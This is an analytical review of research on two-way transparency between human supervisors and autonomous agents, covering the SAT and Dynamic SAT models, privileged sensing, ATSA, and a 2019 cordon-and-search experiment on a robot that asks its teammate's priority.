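# Bidirectional transparency: how supervisors and AI agents make their intent clear to each other during a task

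## Why a supervisor's intent has to reach the agent

Bidirectional transparency is a design goal for teams that pair a person with a robot or computer program that can choose some of its own actions. A team reaches it when each side understands the other's goals, reasoning and expectations well enough to act on them. Exchanging messages is not enough, because the messages may not change what either side does. The idea belongs to human factors, the study of how people use machines, and researchers at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory did much to shape it during the 2010s. They first worked on helping soldiers understand what their machines were doing, and only later on conveying the soldiers' goals and priorities to the machines. As late as 2018, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues wrote in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* that how far this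 would help a team "remains to be seen".

### Supervising a machine that plans for itself

In such a team, the agent is a robot or program that works towards a goal with some independence. The supervisor is the person who directs or monitors it and has the final say. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes supervisory control as a kind of interdependence, in which the person monitors the agent, receives feedback from it and tells it what to do next. This appeals to armed forces because one operator can look after several vehicles. According to the same review, an operator who does so can lose track of the situation, rely too heavily on the machine or let old skills decay.

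Suppose a robot is carrying water and ammunition to a rally point while a supervisor follows it on a screen. It can take a road, which takes twenty minutes, or a track behind a ridge, which takes fifty. The supervisor wants the load there fast, so the robot weights time heavily and chooses the road. Ten minutes in, the supervisor learns by radio that mortars have hit the road further on and that the troops at the rally point can do without the supplies until evening. Safety now matters more than speed. The robot might detect the shelling with its own sensors, but a person has to tell it that the troops can wait, because that is a fact about what people want.

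To supervise the robot well, the person needs what Endsley (1995) called situation awareness, which has three levels. Perception is noticing the relevant things, here the robot's position, its fuel, and the mark on the map where the shells fell. Comprehension is putting these together to understand that the robot is using the road to save time and that the road is now the wrong place to be. Projection is predicting what will happen next, in this case that the robot will reach the shelled stretch in four minutes. In Endsley's theory, each level depends on the one before.

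Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, turned these levels into a specification for the agent's display. Level 1 of their model, SAT, covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. The supply robot would show its position, the rally point and the road it means to follow. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. The robot would show that it chose the road because time matters most, and that it ruled out the riverbed as impassable. Level 3 covers predicted outcomes, so the display would give an arrival time, the fuel left at the end, and some indication of how far to trust those figures. Unlike Endsley's levels, these need not build on each other, so a supervisor in a hurry may do well enough with the proposed action and the predicted result, without the reasons.

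All of this goes from the agent to the human, by definition. Chen, Procci and colleagues define transparency as a "descriptive quality of an interface", meaning how well it lets an operator comprehend the agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. They defined it this way because operators sometimes follow a machine that is wrong and sometimes reject one that is right, and the display was meant to make both errors rarer. They did not expect transparency to raise trust as such, since an accurate display of an unreliable system ought to lower it. Their table of outcomes sorts cases by whether the agent is accurate and whether the operator accepts its suggestion, overrides it with a good adjustment or overrides it with a bad one. The table does not cover what the agent might learn from an override.

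They do mention communication from the human to the agent. They repeat an earlier list of features of transparent automation and recommend that interfaces include one of them, "directability", which lets operators modify a system's assumptions and guide its problem-solving. They also describe a squad robot that receives and interprets information from its operator, and a planner for unmanned vehicles that takes short spoken commands. So agents in 2014 could take orders, but none of the three SAT levels covers what the human should convey or how anyone would check that the agent had understood it.

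Orders are also a poor substitute for conveying intent. A good SAT display shows the supervisor that the robot has chosen the road to save time, so she spots the mismatch at once and can order it onto the track. But the robot still gives time the same weight, so at the next fork it heads for the quicker way and she has to step in again. If she could change the weight itself, one message would cover every later fork. This hardly matters for a robot that makes two choices in an afternoon, and overriding it may be simpler and safer than explaining her intent. Conveying intent becomes more useful as the agent makes more choices between her checks of the screen.

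Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent indicates that its plan respects constraints x, y and z. The operator knows from intelligence reports the agent can't access that z is unimportant, and tells the agent to plan around x and y alone. This requires a display that shows z, so the operator can see that it is affecting the plan, and an agent that can drop it. They also claim that an agent "could not optimise its plans" without understanding the human's intent, constraints and overall objective. Strictly speaking, it can still optimise, but it may do so for the wrong objective, as when the supply robot finds the fastest route and its supervisor no longer wants it.

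### What a robot shows about itself and about people

A year before the SAT report, Lyons (2013) complained in *Being Transparent about Transparency* that researchers understood transparency too narrowly. They had used the word for explanations of odd behaviour, reliability figures, or accounts of how a system analyses data, each in isolation. Lyons proposed a wider scheme with two parts.

Robot-to-human transparency is what the robot conveys about itself and its view of the world. Lyons divides it into four "models", or bodies of knowledge that the user should come to share, which cover the robot's purpose, current task, way of analysing data and understanding of its surroundings. In one of his examples, a search-and-rescue robot hovers over one spot for a long time. A user who knows it is checking a victim for signs of life will leave it alone, but one who thinks it is returning to base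 will suspect a fault. If the robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with ground sensors, a user who learns that the ground sensors have become unreliable knows to take over more of the navigation.

In robot-of-human transparency, the robot shows what it believes about the person, where a "belief" is an estimate that the software holds and acts on. Lyons's teamwork model covers who does which task and how much autonomy the robot currently has. His human state model covers the person's cognitive, emotional and physical condition. A robot that detects overload might recommend taking on more of the work itself. One that detects fatigue might sound an alarm or even take control, and carmakers were then developing systems to do this for drowsy drivers.

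If the supply robot's screen displayed "supervisor's priority: speed", that would be robot-of-human transparency, and the supervisor would immediately see that the robot's belief was stale. Lyons names the user's goals among the things such systems need to understand. But the two models he describes cover the division of labour and the person's condition, and neither includes goals as a separate element.

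In Lyons's scheme, both kinds of message travel from the robot to the person. The label "of human" can be misread, but it means only that the message is about the person. A car may announce that its driver is exhausted, take over the steering, and be wrong, and nothing in the scheme requires the designers to let the driver object. Lyons comes close to proposing a channel from the person to the robot in two places. He would like people to be able to switch a robot between levels of automation, and he suggests that users might manipulate a display of the division of labour as well as read it. *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context* (Lyons and Havig, 2014) later described the requirement as "shared awareness and shared intent", which an agent can hardly achieve just by sending messages.

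### The Autonomous Squad Member

The Autonomous Squad Member displayed some of this on a screen. It is a robotic mule, simulated in the experiments, that carries supplies for an infantry squad on foot and makes its own way to a rally point. As Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe it, the robot takes in its surroundings, the outcomes of its past actions, its remaining resources and the current state of its human teammates. It uses these to work out which of several competing "motivators", such as saving time or saving resources, to prioritize. It then picks an action (move on, go round an obstacle, seek cover) and predicts how that will affect its resources.

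Small icons in a corner of the display summarize the plan, the top motivator and the predicted outcome. Bhaskara describes one version in which red blocks beside an icon showed predicted resource use: one for low, two for moderate and three for severe. A half-transparent block meant that use might reach that level. If the robot could not locate a hazard exactly, the display drew a larger, fainter field around it. The display also showed what the robot had inferred its human squad was doing. This is the item that matters for two-way transparency, because a soldier could tell at a glance whether the robot had interpreted the squad's last move correctly.

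Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues call this "an initial step" towards bidirectional transparency, which is a fair description. The robot infers what the squad is doing by watching it, then reports what it has inferred. If the robot is wrong, the person can see the error but can't correct it through the display. The researchers planned to add controls for human input, such as a way to change the priority of constraints, in a future study. What people are doing is also weak evidence of what they want. A squad that has stopped behind a wall may be hiding, resting or waiting for supplies, and the robot should behave differently in each case.

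The experiments on the display have the same limits. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report one in which participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of the robot. Each participant used four versions of the display, in varying order. The simplest showed only level 1 information, and the others successively added reasoning, projections and uncertainty. With projections, participants understood the robot's reasons better than with status and reasoning alone, and they predicted its future state better than with either of the simpler displays. They also reported more trust in the robot. Adding uncertainty information brought no further gain, and workload did not differ between the displays.

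Other experiments found similar results for workload but mixed results for situation awareness and trust. *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) found no difference in workload between displays. *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) also found no difference in workload, but did find effects on situation awareness and trust. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) divided 45 participants among three displays and found no significant differences in their answers to questions about the situation. Trust rose over the session only in the group that saw the robot's status and reasoning but not its projections.

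These results don't show whether seeing the robot's interpretation of the squad helped anyone. In the experiment with four displays, even the plainest display included that interpretation, so no comparison isolates its effect. In the earlier experiment, Boyce and colleagues wrote that a soldier needs feedback on how their own actions affect the system's understanding, but a participant's view of the mission could not change the robot's course because the simulated robot was an icon moving along a preset path. The researchers measured what people knew about the robot and how they felt about it, but not what information the robot had about them. In a later study, described in the U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*, people watched a robot make a mistake, and the researchers were again interested in people's opinion of the robot, specifically its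 reliability.

Later work went after the missing half. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues extended SAT with a "privileged loop" that lets the human into the agent's decisions, and Lakhmani (2019) varied how a robot communicates with its human teammate in a cordon-and-search exercise. Such systems can fall short in more than one place. Give the supply robot's screen the line "supervisor's priority: speed", and the supervisor at least learns why it is still on the road. Add a menu from which she can pick "safety", and she can answer. But if the route planner never reads the menu setting, the robot drives on into the shelling, however well she understands it and however much she likes the display. Any claim to two-way transparency therefore has to face three separate questions:

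1. Does the agent show what it believes about the human?
2. Can the human correct that belief, or add to it?
3. Does the correction change what the agent does?

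## The Dynamic SAT model: two-way exchange that updates as the task changes

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* presents a design in which the supervisor can respond to the agent as well as read its display. The Dynamic SAT model keeps the three levels of the earlier model, which cover what the agent is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. In the new version, the agent must revise the other levels when one changes, and the supervisor can alter the agent's information at any level. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues intended the model for agents that can learn from human input or at least understand it, and it is of little use for a robot that follows a preset path.

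The model also draws on research on human teams. People who work well together know both the job and each other's skills and duties, which lets them predict what a colleague will do next. So the agent should also show how it understands the division of labour, as in Lyons's teamwork model.

### How a change in one part reaches the others

The model treats the three levels as components of the agent's decision-making: Goals and Actions, Reasoning, and Projections. Projections include the future states the agent expects and its own limitations, such as how often it has failed before. Arrows run in both directions between every pair of components.

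The feed-forward arrows run from goals towards projections. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues illustrate them with an imaginary autonomous vehicle that has to visit two places, a tree and a sign. The vehicle picks the tree, so it now predicts arriving there and not at the sign. The choice also means that, for the moment, it only has to reason about the constraints on the way to the tree. When it meets an obstruction, it updates its prediction to account for it.

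The feedback arrows run the other way. By the time the vehicle reaches the tree, it has learned something about the ground and how well it can manoeuvre there. When it turns to its next goal, the sign, its reasoning includes a new rule from that experience, to avoid that obstruction, so it plans a route around it. It expects to reach the sign but gets stuck in a mud puddle. Its actual state no longer matches its prediction, so it drops the sign for now and adopts the goal of getting out of the mud. The new goal sets the feed-forward arrows going again, and the vehicle has to work out new constraints and predictions.

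The arrows help a supervisor see which parts of a display are out of date. Once the vehicle is trying to get out of the mud, the arrival time for the sign is wrong, and the reasons for the route no longer explain what the vehicle is doing. A display could satisfy all three levels of the 2014 model at one moment and show a mixture of old and new information a minute later.

The example doesn't fit the diagram exactly, though. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues place the obstruction under the arrow from reasoning to projections, but it starts outside the vehicle, and none of the six arrows covers how the vehicle notices it. They do mention that the environment informs the loops, so perhaps the arrows only describe what happens after the vehicle has taken in a fact. No arrow quite fits the vehicle's move from the tree to the sign either, because that move follows success, and the arrow from projections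 back to goals deals with failure. More importantly for two-way transparency, the vehicle finds the obstruction, remembers it and tries to free itself without a supervisor, and nobody speaks to it at any point.

A year later, Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, redefined the loops in terms of time. Feed-forward changes belong to the present step of the task and feedback changes to the next one. They expect the transition between the two to be orderly in most situations, with only minor adjustments, and to speed up when something unforeseen happens. Their example also includes a person.

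### The privileged loop

The agent's surroundings affect its decisions, whether or not anyone intends them to. A human teammate does too, but Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues also give that person a "privileged loop", the ability to step in at any time to change the plan, question the reasoning or add information that bears on the predicted outcome. The exchange is two-way but unequal, because the agent can send information that influences the person's decisions but has no matching right to alter them. One of their diagrams shows the human and agent each sharing goals, reasoning and projections, which suggests a more equal partnership. Barnes and colleagues explicitly call the human the "senior partner".

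In the paper's example, an agent that plans in real time has chosen a ground robot to watch a bridge. The robot falls behind schedule while the surveillance becomes more urgent. The supervisor can raise the importance of timeliness in the agent's objective. The agent then computes a new course of action for her to assess. Alternatively, she can suggest a course of action herself, such as redirecting an unmanned aircraft to the bridge, and let the agent assess the consequences.

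If she raises the weight on timeliness, the agent still chooses how to save time. It may think of the aircraft on its own, or of a second ground robot that she had forgotten about. But she can't be sure in advance what it will choose, and an agent that prioritizes speed might take a reckless shortcut, so it makes sense for her to assess the revised plan. Proposing the aircraft has the same drawback as ordering the supply robot onto the track, since the agent learns nothing about her priorities. But the agent can respond to a proposal, and it may warn her that using the aircraft would leave a convoy without cover.

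She needs controls to use the loop. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues want each SAT component to allow "tweaking", meaning that the person can correct the agent's errors or give it information it lacks. Here is how that might work in the bridge example, with invented details.

| Component | The agent shows | The supervisor corrects | The supervisor adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and Actions | The ground robot will watch the bridge from the south bank | It should watch from the north bank | The bridge now matters more than the crossroads |
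| Reasoning | The ground robot uses the least fuel | Fuel is not short today | Timeliness now matters more than fuel |
| Projections | The robot will arrive in forty minutes | The ford on its route is slower than the map suggests | Enemy vehicles could reach the bridge in twenty |

As on the supply run, some of these entries are facts a sensor could have supplied, such as the slow ford, and others are priorities that have to come from people. A system might handle one kind well and the other badly, so a designer who reports only that an agent "accepts human input" leaves out which kind it handles well.

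In the proposal, people also have to convey their decision-making within the framework of the agent's own, as Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues put it. In practice, the supervisor can adjust only the quantities that the agent already uses. If the bridge planner has no term for staying away from a village during a funeral, the supervisor cannot add one by adjusting the others, and she has to go back to dictating the route.

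Ordinary language might be a solution. For IMPACT, a system in which an agent plans missions for several kinds of unmanned vehicle, they suggested adding a chat box where the operator could type input at any of the three levels. They recognised that either the operator would need extensive training or the agent would have to understand natural language reliably. Barnes and colleagues show why the latter was difficult. Someone who tells a robot to put a glass of water down doesn't want it to drop the glass or set it on the floor. A person would look for a table and ask only if there was no obvious place. Researchers had used a compromise called Controlled English, which restricts the vocabulary to one domain, for intelligence analysis in the laboratory. Barnes and colleagues feared that it would be brittle when new elements entered the situation, which is when a supervisor most needs to communicate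 with the agent.

### Why a plan depends on what the supervisor wants

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues base their claim about optimising plans on the argument for agent-to-human transparency, applied in reverse. A person can't intervene well if she doesn't know the agent's plan, the state it is trying to reach or its reasoning. They hold that the agent is just as handicapped if it doesn't know her intent, constraints and overall objective. The person and the agent therefore each have to share their reasoning with the other.

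The three items on their list affect planning in different ways. Constraints determine which plans are admissible. An agent that doesn't know the eastern approach to the bridge is closed may plan a route along it. Intent, in the sense of priorities, determines which admissible plan is best when one is faster and another safer. The overall objective matters most when a plan fails. Barnes and colleagues draw on the military notion of commander's intent, which conveys the commander's objective rather than a specific plan for reaching it. Their example is to take an objective in the shortest time with the least loss of life. Subordinates who know this can discard the chosen plan if they find a better one during the battle.

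The vehicle in the mud would benefit from something similar. It could spend an hour working itself free, or it could report that it is stuck so that someone can send another vehicle to the sign. The right choice depends on why someone wanted a vehicle there, and nobody has given it that information.

This part of the argument seems right, but the supervisor needs to understand the agent more than the agent needs to understand her. She is responsible for judging what it does, while the agent has no such responsibility for her and needs to know only as much of her intent as would change its choice. If the aircraft is faster, safer and cheaper than the ground robot, the agent can pick it without knowing how she weighs speed against safety. If one plan is faster and the other safer, the agent needs her priorities, but it might get them from a standing default, from her past choices, or by offering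 her both plans and seeing which she takes.

The argument therefore supports a need for certain information about what people want, but not for a running account of the supervisor's reasoning. In an Army Research Laboratory release, *Army scientists improve human-agent teaming by making AI agents more transparent* (2018), Chen describes bidirectional transparency in more demanding terms, as human and agent "being mutually transparent about their reasoning process". In IMPACT, as Barnes and colleagues describe it, the operator conveys only the general outline of a plan and a set of criteria.

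IMPACT's displays suggest a better argument for two-way exchange than the one from symmetry. They show how well each of the agent's options meets the operator's own criteria. An operator who asked for speed may see that the fastest plan leaves a gate unguarded, and realise that speed matters less to her than she thought. People often don't know their priorities precisely until they see the trade-offs. If so, no single briefing at the start could convey those priorities, however good the interface, and the supervisor needs to be able to revise them in response to the agent's display.

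### Tested displays, untested replies

The experiments behind the model varied what the agent showed to the human. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues review work on the Autonomous Squad Member and on RoboLeader, an agent that mediates between an operator and a team of robots. In two experiments by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles through a simulated environment while doing other tasks, and RoboLeader recommended changes of route. One version only notified them of the recommendation. Another also gave the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and the fullest version added how old the report was, such as one hour.

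When participants knew about their original route but not the alternative, the reason made them less complacent and improved their choices without adding to their workload. Adding the age of the report removed the benefit. When participants had information about both routes, the reasons helped little and seemed to harm the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency.

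IMPACT gave more encouraging results. Mercado and colleagues (2016) had students choose between plans that a simulated agent proposed. The students performed best when the display showed all three SAT levels, and they were also best at accepting the agent's correct recommendations and rejecting its wrong ones. Response time and workload did not increase. Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with uncertainty added separately, and the fullest display again produced the best performance, though participants took longer to respond.

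None of these experiments compared an agent that received the operator's priorities with one that did not, although the full IMPACT system already had a channel for them. The operator picks a "play", a template for a type of mission, and sets priorities for timeliness, sensors and weapons. The agent optimises its plans to fit them. If enemy activity appears near the east gates, for example, the operator can change the criteria and the agent devises a new plan. According to Barnes and colleagues, a simulation with serving military experts at the end of the programme showed that combining human and AI planning was useful. But a demonstration of the whole system can't isolate the effect of the operator's priorities. The controlled experiments might have done so, but they used a simpler simulation without that channel.

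So the claim that human input helps the agent was a conjecture. Chen presented it as one in the Army release, hypothesising that transparency from the human "should support the agent's planning and performance". RoboLeader's participants did worse with the longest messages, and Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues "posit" that people who could specify their needs to the agent would keep the benefits of transparency without being overloaded with information.

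RoboLeader gives this only weak support. The harmful addition was a couple of words long, and the researchers suspected that the trouble was its ambiguity more than its length. With an hour-old report of fog, for example, the operator can't tell whether the fog has since lifted or thickened. Being able to ask would help, which favours two-way communication, but so would a clearer message in the first place. Telling an agent what to leave out is also work, and the operator has to do it at the busiest times. *Army scientists improve human-agent teaming by making AI agents more transparent* describes the main design challenge as supporting the exchange in real time without overwhelming the person with information and extra work. In 2018 nobody had measured whether two-way communication reduces the operator's workload or adds to it.

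Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues also hope that a reciprocal relationship will reduce bias. They cite a flight-planning experiment by Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) in which a support system made a poor recommendation. Thirty-six per cent of the participants who saw the recommendation before exploring on their own chose it. Letting people explore first would be an obvious remedy, and it requires no message to the system.

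### What the model leaves open

The model contains no equations, so whoever programs the agent must decide how far a changed goal should shift a projection and how large a mismatch should trigger a new plan. The second decision is easy for the vehicle stuck in the mud, but harder for a robot that is four minutes late for the bridge. If the robot makes a new plan at every small delay, it will keep changing route, and its display will change faster than the supervisor can read it. If it waits for a big delay, she will learn about the problem too late to do anything.

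Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues also do not explain what should happen when the supervisor's input contradicts the agent's evidence. Suppose she says that the ford is passable while the robot's sensors indicate deep water. Under the privileged loop, the robot would presumably defer to her. That is reasonable when she is setting a priority, but the robot may be lost in deep water if it defers to her on a question of fact.

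They also don't say who should speak when, except that the person may step in at any time. Barnes and colleagues add that each team member must know when to send a partner information and when to ask for it, but they don't offer a rule. They also give a reason to doubt that the person should always be able to step in. In a driverless car, a display that suggests immediate action may prompt the driver to intervene inappropriately, or too slowly to avert an accident. They would leave emergencies to the automation and have people supervise slower decisions, such as how to avoid a traffic jam. They even allow for systems that shoot down an incoming missile on their own once a deadline has passed. If they are right, the supervisor must lose the right to step in when events move too fast for her, and designers need to decide beforehand when that happens.

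The biggest difficulty with calling the model "dynamic" is that the SAT experiments didn't test dynamic tasks. Barnes and colleagues, who include Chen and Lakhmani, concede that the experiments measured performance on static decisions. Each trial was "a frozen slice of time" that didn't depend on the one before, so no participant had to deal with the consequences of an earlier correction or find out whether the agent had applied it to its next decision. The model's arrows and privileged loop are meant for those situations. Evidence that a good display helps people judge a single plan is useful, but it doesn't show how well the model handles a series of connected decisions.

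A defender could reply that this is too much to ask of the model, which can be useful as a checklist without equations. Designers used the original SAT model as a guide to information requirements, to decide what to put on a screen before testing whether it helped. The dynamic version can guide the design of the return channel in the same way. For instance, anyone who goes through it component by component will notice if a planner with adjustable priorities gives its operator no way to correct a prediction.

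That seems a fair defence of the model as a design aid, but it doesn't support Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues' other claim, that two-way transparency makes teams perform better. To test that claim, researchers would have to change the supervisor's priorities halfway through a mission. Some participants would have a working control, some only a display, and some a control that has no effect on the planner. The last group matters because people may feel more in command simply from having something to adjust.

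### Sensing the supervisor instead of asking her

An agent might also learn about its supervisor without her telling it anything. When Barnes and colleagues introduce the privileged loop, they cite *The Privileged Sensing Framework* by Marathe, Metcalfe and colleagues (2018). That framework combines information from people and machines and gives special rights to one source or another, depending on the characteristics of each, the task and the performance goals. Privilege can therefore shift from moment to moment, whereas in the Dynamic SAT model it always belongs to the human.

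An Army Research Laboratory release, *New study challenges long-accepted views on human-autonomy interaction* (2017), describes the human in this framework as "a special class of sensor" instead of the absolute arbiter of commands. Marathe argues that designers often treat people as a failsafe for when automation performs poorly, but even skilled people make mistakes because they tire and their attention wanders. A system with a current estimate of a person's capabilities could rely on her less when she is likely to be wrong and step in when her decision would lead to disaster. According to the release, the framework still preserves the human as a central authority, but it is hard to see how that can hold when the system overrules her.

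Marathe reports that the framework significantly improved the joint performance of humans and machines in simulation experiments, and that further studies extended it to driving, target detection, and command and control. That is more evidence than the Dynamic SAT model had for its human-to-agent half, but it concerns a different kind of input. Suppose the supervisor of the bridge mission has been awake for twenty hours. If she reports a truck on the bridge, the system has good grounds to trust a camera over her. If she says that she wants the bridge under observation by noon, her fatigue is not a reason to trust a camera instead, because a camera can't detect what she wants. She may have pressed the wrong key, so the agent could reasonably ask her to confirm. But if the system discounted her statement like a noisy sensor reading, it would be replacing her objective with its own guess.

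Sensing does have the advantage of requiring no effort from the supervisor. The agent could use it to detect that she is overloaded and that this is a bad time for a question, which people are bad at announcing. It seems useful for deciding how and when the agent should communicate, but she would probably still need to state her priorities.

### Agent Teaming Situation Awareness

In *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) credit the Dynamic SAT model with repairing the original, which dealt with the operator's awareness and neglected the agent's. But they argue that it fails to explain why transparency helps a team. They think transparency helps by giving the members common "activated mental models", meaning the knowledge of how a situation works that currently has priority in each member's mind. They add that a successful team needs more than transparency.

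Gao and colleagues' framework describes the human and the AI by the same cycle, in which each acts on its model of the situation and revises that model based on what happens. A further cycle describes the team as a whole and consists of a shared understanding, joint control and the world that both members act on. What one member knows becomes part of the shared understanding only through an exchange between members. Gao and colleagues call this exchange the transactive part and regard it as more critical to the team than anything that happens within either member.

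They illustrate this with a driver watching a film while the car's adaptive cruise control is in charge. The car detects a hazard and gives a visual and audible warning. The driver misses it because he is concentrating on the film, and the car doesn't detect that his eyes and ears are busy. By the time he notices, the car may already have identified the danger or predicted how it will develop, and it gives him this information through a head-up display or a voice assistant. He takes over, but he and the car steer together for a while because people need time to recover when they return to a task. Once both have confirmed that the hazard has passed, the car drives by itself again.

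The Dynamic SAT diagrams can't represent the missed warning, because they show that a message can pass but not whether the recipient attends to it. They also leave out the period when control is changing hands. Inattention may be less of a problem when the agent is the one receiving the message, since Gao and colleagues note that an AI can treat all its information equally or adjust its priorities more flexibly than a person can. But software can store a message without using it, as with the supply robot whose planner never reads the menu setting.

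Gao and colleagues' view of authority is close to that of Chen and her colleagues. They think the AI should align its mental model with the human's and leave the final decision to the person. But they make an exception that recalls Marathe, asking for mechanisms to prevent excessive human control in cases such as a drunk driver or a suicidal pilot. They don't say how the system would distinguish such a case from an ordinary decision it disagrees with.

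The framework is no better tested than the model it criticises. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it needs empirical validation, which has to wait for ways of measuring a team's awareness during the task. In the probe technique they discuss, researchers freeze the task and ask people to recall what was happening. Gao and colleagues think this captures only a small part of what matters. In another method, the Co-ordinated Assessment of Situation Awareness of Teams, researchers put a "roadblock" in the team's way and assess how its members perceive it and respond together. A ground robot that falls behind schedule just as the bridge becomes urgent would make a good roadblock. Gao and colleagues find this method inadequate too, because it doesn't measure what happens within each cycle of coordination. It would show whether the team got something to the bridge in time, but to find out whether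 the supervisor's message made the difference, researchers would have to vary what she could tell the agent.

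## A robot that asks as well as tells: the first cordon-and-search experiment

One of the researchers behind the Dynamic SAT model soon tested part of it. Lakhmani's doctoral dissertation at the University of Central Florida, *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming* (2019), compared a robot that only gave its human teammate information with one that also asked for some. Lakhmani, Wright and two colleagues followed it with two conference papers. *Exploring the Effect of Communication Patterns and Transparency on Performance* (2019) covered how well people did their job, and *Exploring the Effect of Communication Patterns and Transparency on the Attitudes Towards Robots* (2019) covered what they thought of the robot. The papers' findings match those in the dissertation, so the three are best counted as one experiment.

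Lakhmani sorts messages by who starts the exchange. A robot "pushes" information when it volunteers it and "pulls" information when it asks a question. People can do both, and a human push can be anything from mentioning a fact to changing the robot's priorities. The experiment compared robot push alone with robot push and pull together. It did not vary human push, which is what a supervisor does when she uses the privileged loop.

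The conference papers call the push-and-pull pattern "bidirectional". In the dissertation, Lakhmani calls it "transactional", after a theory in which people build on one another's messages, but concedes that a continuous exchange of that kind was not feasible. Participants instead got the same multiple-choice question repeatedly.

### Watching the street while the robot searches

In a cordon-and-search operation, some soldiers seal off a place while others search it. In this experiment, a simulated robot searched a building for high-value targets while the participant kept watch outside. Because the participant had a separate job and could not give the robot orders, they were closer to a colleague than a supervisor.

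The participant worked with two monitors. One showed the street as a soldier would see it, with six buttons for reporting a person, a dangerous person, an ordinary vehicle, a dangerous vehicle, a vehicle blocking the view, or someone approaching the building. The robot was supposed to chase any intruder out of the building.

The other monitor showed the robot's side of the operation, with a map, its camera feed and messages from command. Inside the building, the robot might find a cache of weapons, money or information, or run into a bomb or an intruder. These events affected its goal, its priority and the outcome it predicted, such as delay or damage. Its priority was always either its own safety or keeping information flowing.

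The first of two things Lakhmani varied was what the robot displayed about the team's decisions. In the "agent transparency" conditions, three icons showed the robot's goal, priority and predicted outcome. In the "team transparency" conditions, three more icons showed the robot's estimate of the participant's goal, priority and predicted outcome. These additional icons provided what Lyons calls robot-of-human transparency.

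The second was whether the robot asked anything. In half the conditions, the question "What is your current priority?" periodically replaced the messages from command and the status display, and the participant had to click "information flow" or "robot safety".

Each participant worked through all four combinations, in an order that varied from person to person. Lakhmani told them they had a different robot each time. Of the 49 people recruited through a university participant pool, Lakhmani excluded six because of equipment or experimenter errors, one for incomplete information and two as outliers. The remaining 40 (27 women and 13 men) were civilians with an average age of 21. Participants had to score at least 80 per cent on a series of quizzes about the task before they could start.

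Each scenario lasted about six minutes and included 28 events to identify. The screens went blank five times per scenario, and each time the participant answered ten questions about the situation. After each scenario, participants filled out questionnaires on workload, trust and the robot's character. Lakhmani expected the robot's question to make participants somewhat slower and less accurate and to increase their workload, but also to improve their situation awareness, their trust and their opinion of the robot.

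### What answering cost

The robot's question reduced accuracy somewhat. Participants correctly identified an average of 26.94 events per scenario when the robot asked nothing and 26.49 when it asked (p = .02). They also missed more events, meaning they pressed no button within six seconds. They averaged 0.84 misses per scenario without the question and 1.15 with it (p = .04), or roughly one extra miss every three scenarios.

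Lakhmani measures effect size by omega squared, an estimate of how much of the variation in scores a factor accounts for. It was .03 for misses. The effect on correct identifications was modest by either of the figures the dissertation gives, .06 in the results and .04 in the discussion.

These averages combine the two kinds of display, and the loss was not the same in both.

| Average per scenario, out of 28 events | Robot's own icons, no question | Robot's own icons, question | Both sets of icons, no question | Both sets of icons, question |
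|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 27.30 | 26.28 | 26.58 | 26.70 |
| Wrong button | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Missed | 0.58 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.05 |

When the robot displayed only its own decision process, participants made about one fewer correct identification per scenario with the question than without it. The question did not reduce correct identifications when the robot also displayed its view of the participant. Lakhmani and colleagues report this pattern in their abstract.

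The table gives little evidence that seeing the robot's picture of them protected participants from the negative effect of answering its question. Participants scored highest with the plainest robot, and adding either the extra icons or the question lowered their scores slightly. The icons alone lowered the score from 27.30 to 26.58, a drop more than half as large as the one the question alone caused. Scores with both additions were no worse than with one.

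Lakhmani interprets the result in much the same way. Exchanging information takes time and effort, a "communication overhead", and the extra icons added enough overhead to cancel the advantage of the robot that asked nothing. The statistical interaction is also borderline. Lakhmani reports F(1, 39) = 3.97 with p = .05 and an omega squared of .06, but that F value corresponds to a p of about .053, just above the usual .05 threshold.

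Lakhmani points out that participants missed more events when the robot asked them a question but did not press significantly more wrong buttons, which suggests they were short of time rather than confused. To answer the robot, they had to look away from the street and click on the other monitor.

Reaction times did not change significantly (p = .24 for the question, omega squared .00). The average median was between 1.86 and 1.98 seconds in all four conditions. Lakhmani suggests that some slow decisions were counted as misses. But the six-second limit was about three times as long as a typical response, so a slight delay would rarely have turned a correct answer into a miss. It seems more likely that participants sometimes weren't looking at the street when an event occurred.

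If so, a different interface might remove most of the problem. Lakhmani proposes spoken answers, because people can combine a visual task with a spoken one more easily than with another visual one. Moving the question closer to the view of the street might also help. The robot could also let people delay their answers. *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022) describes a study by Fong and colleagues (2003) in which people guided a robot through a congested area. Most answered its questions, but some waited until they had finished what they were doing.

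For now, Lakhmani recommends this kind of questioning for situations where missing an event matters little, such as entertainment or planning ahead. Missing an event matters much more when someone is guarding a street against dangerous people.

### Situation awareness

Participants knew no more about the situation when the robot questioned them. They answered 66.9 per cent of the awareness questions correctly in both conditions (p = .99, omega squared .00). Scores did not differ significantly at any of Endsley's three levels either. With the robot's question, participants scored about 79 per cent for perception, 75 for comprehension and 43 for projection. Without it, they scored about 78, 74 and 43.

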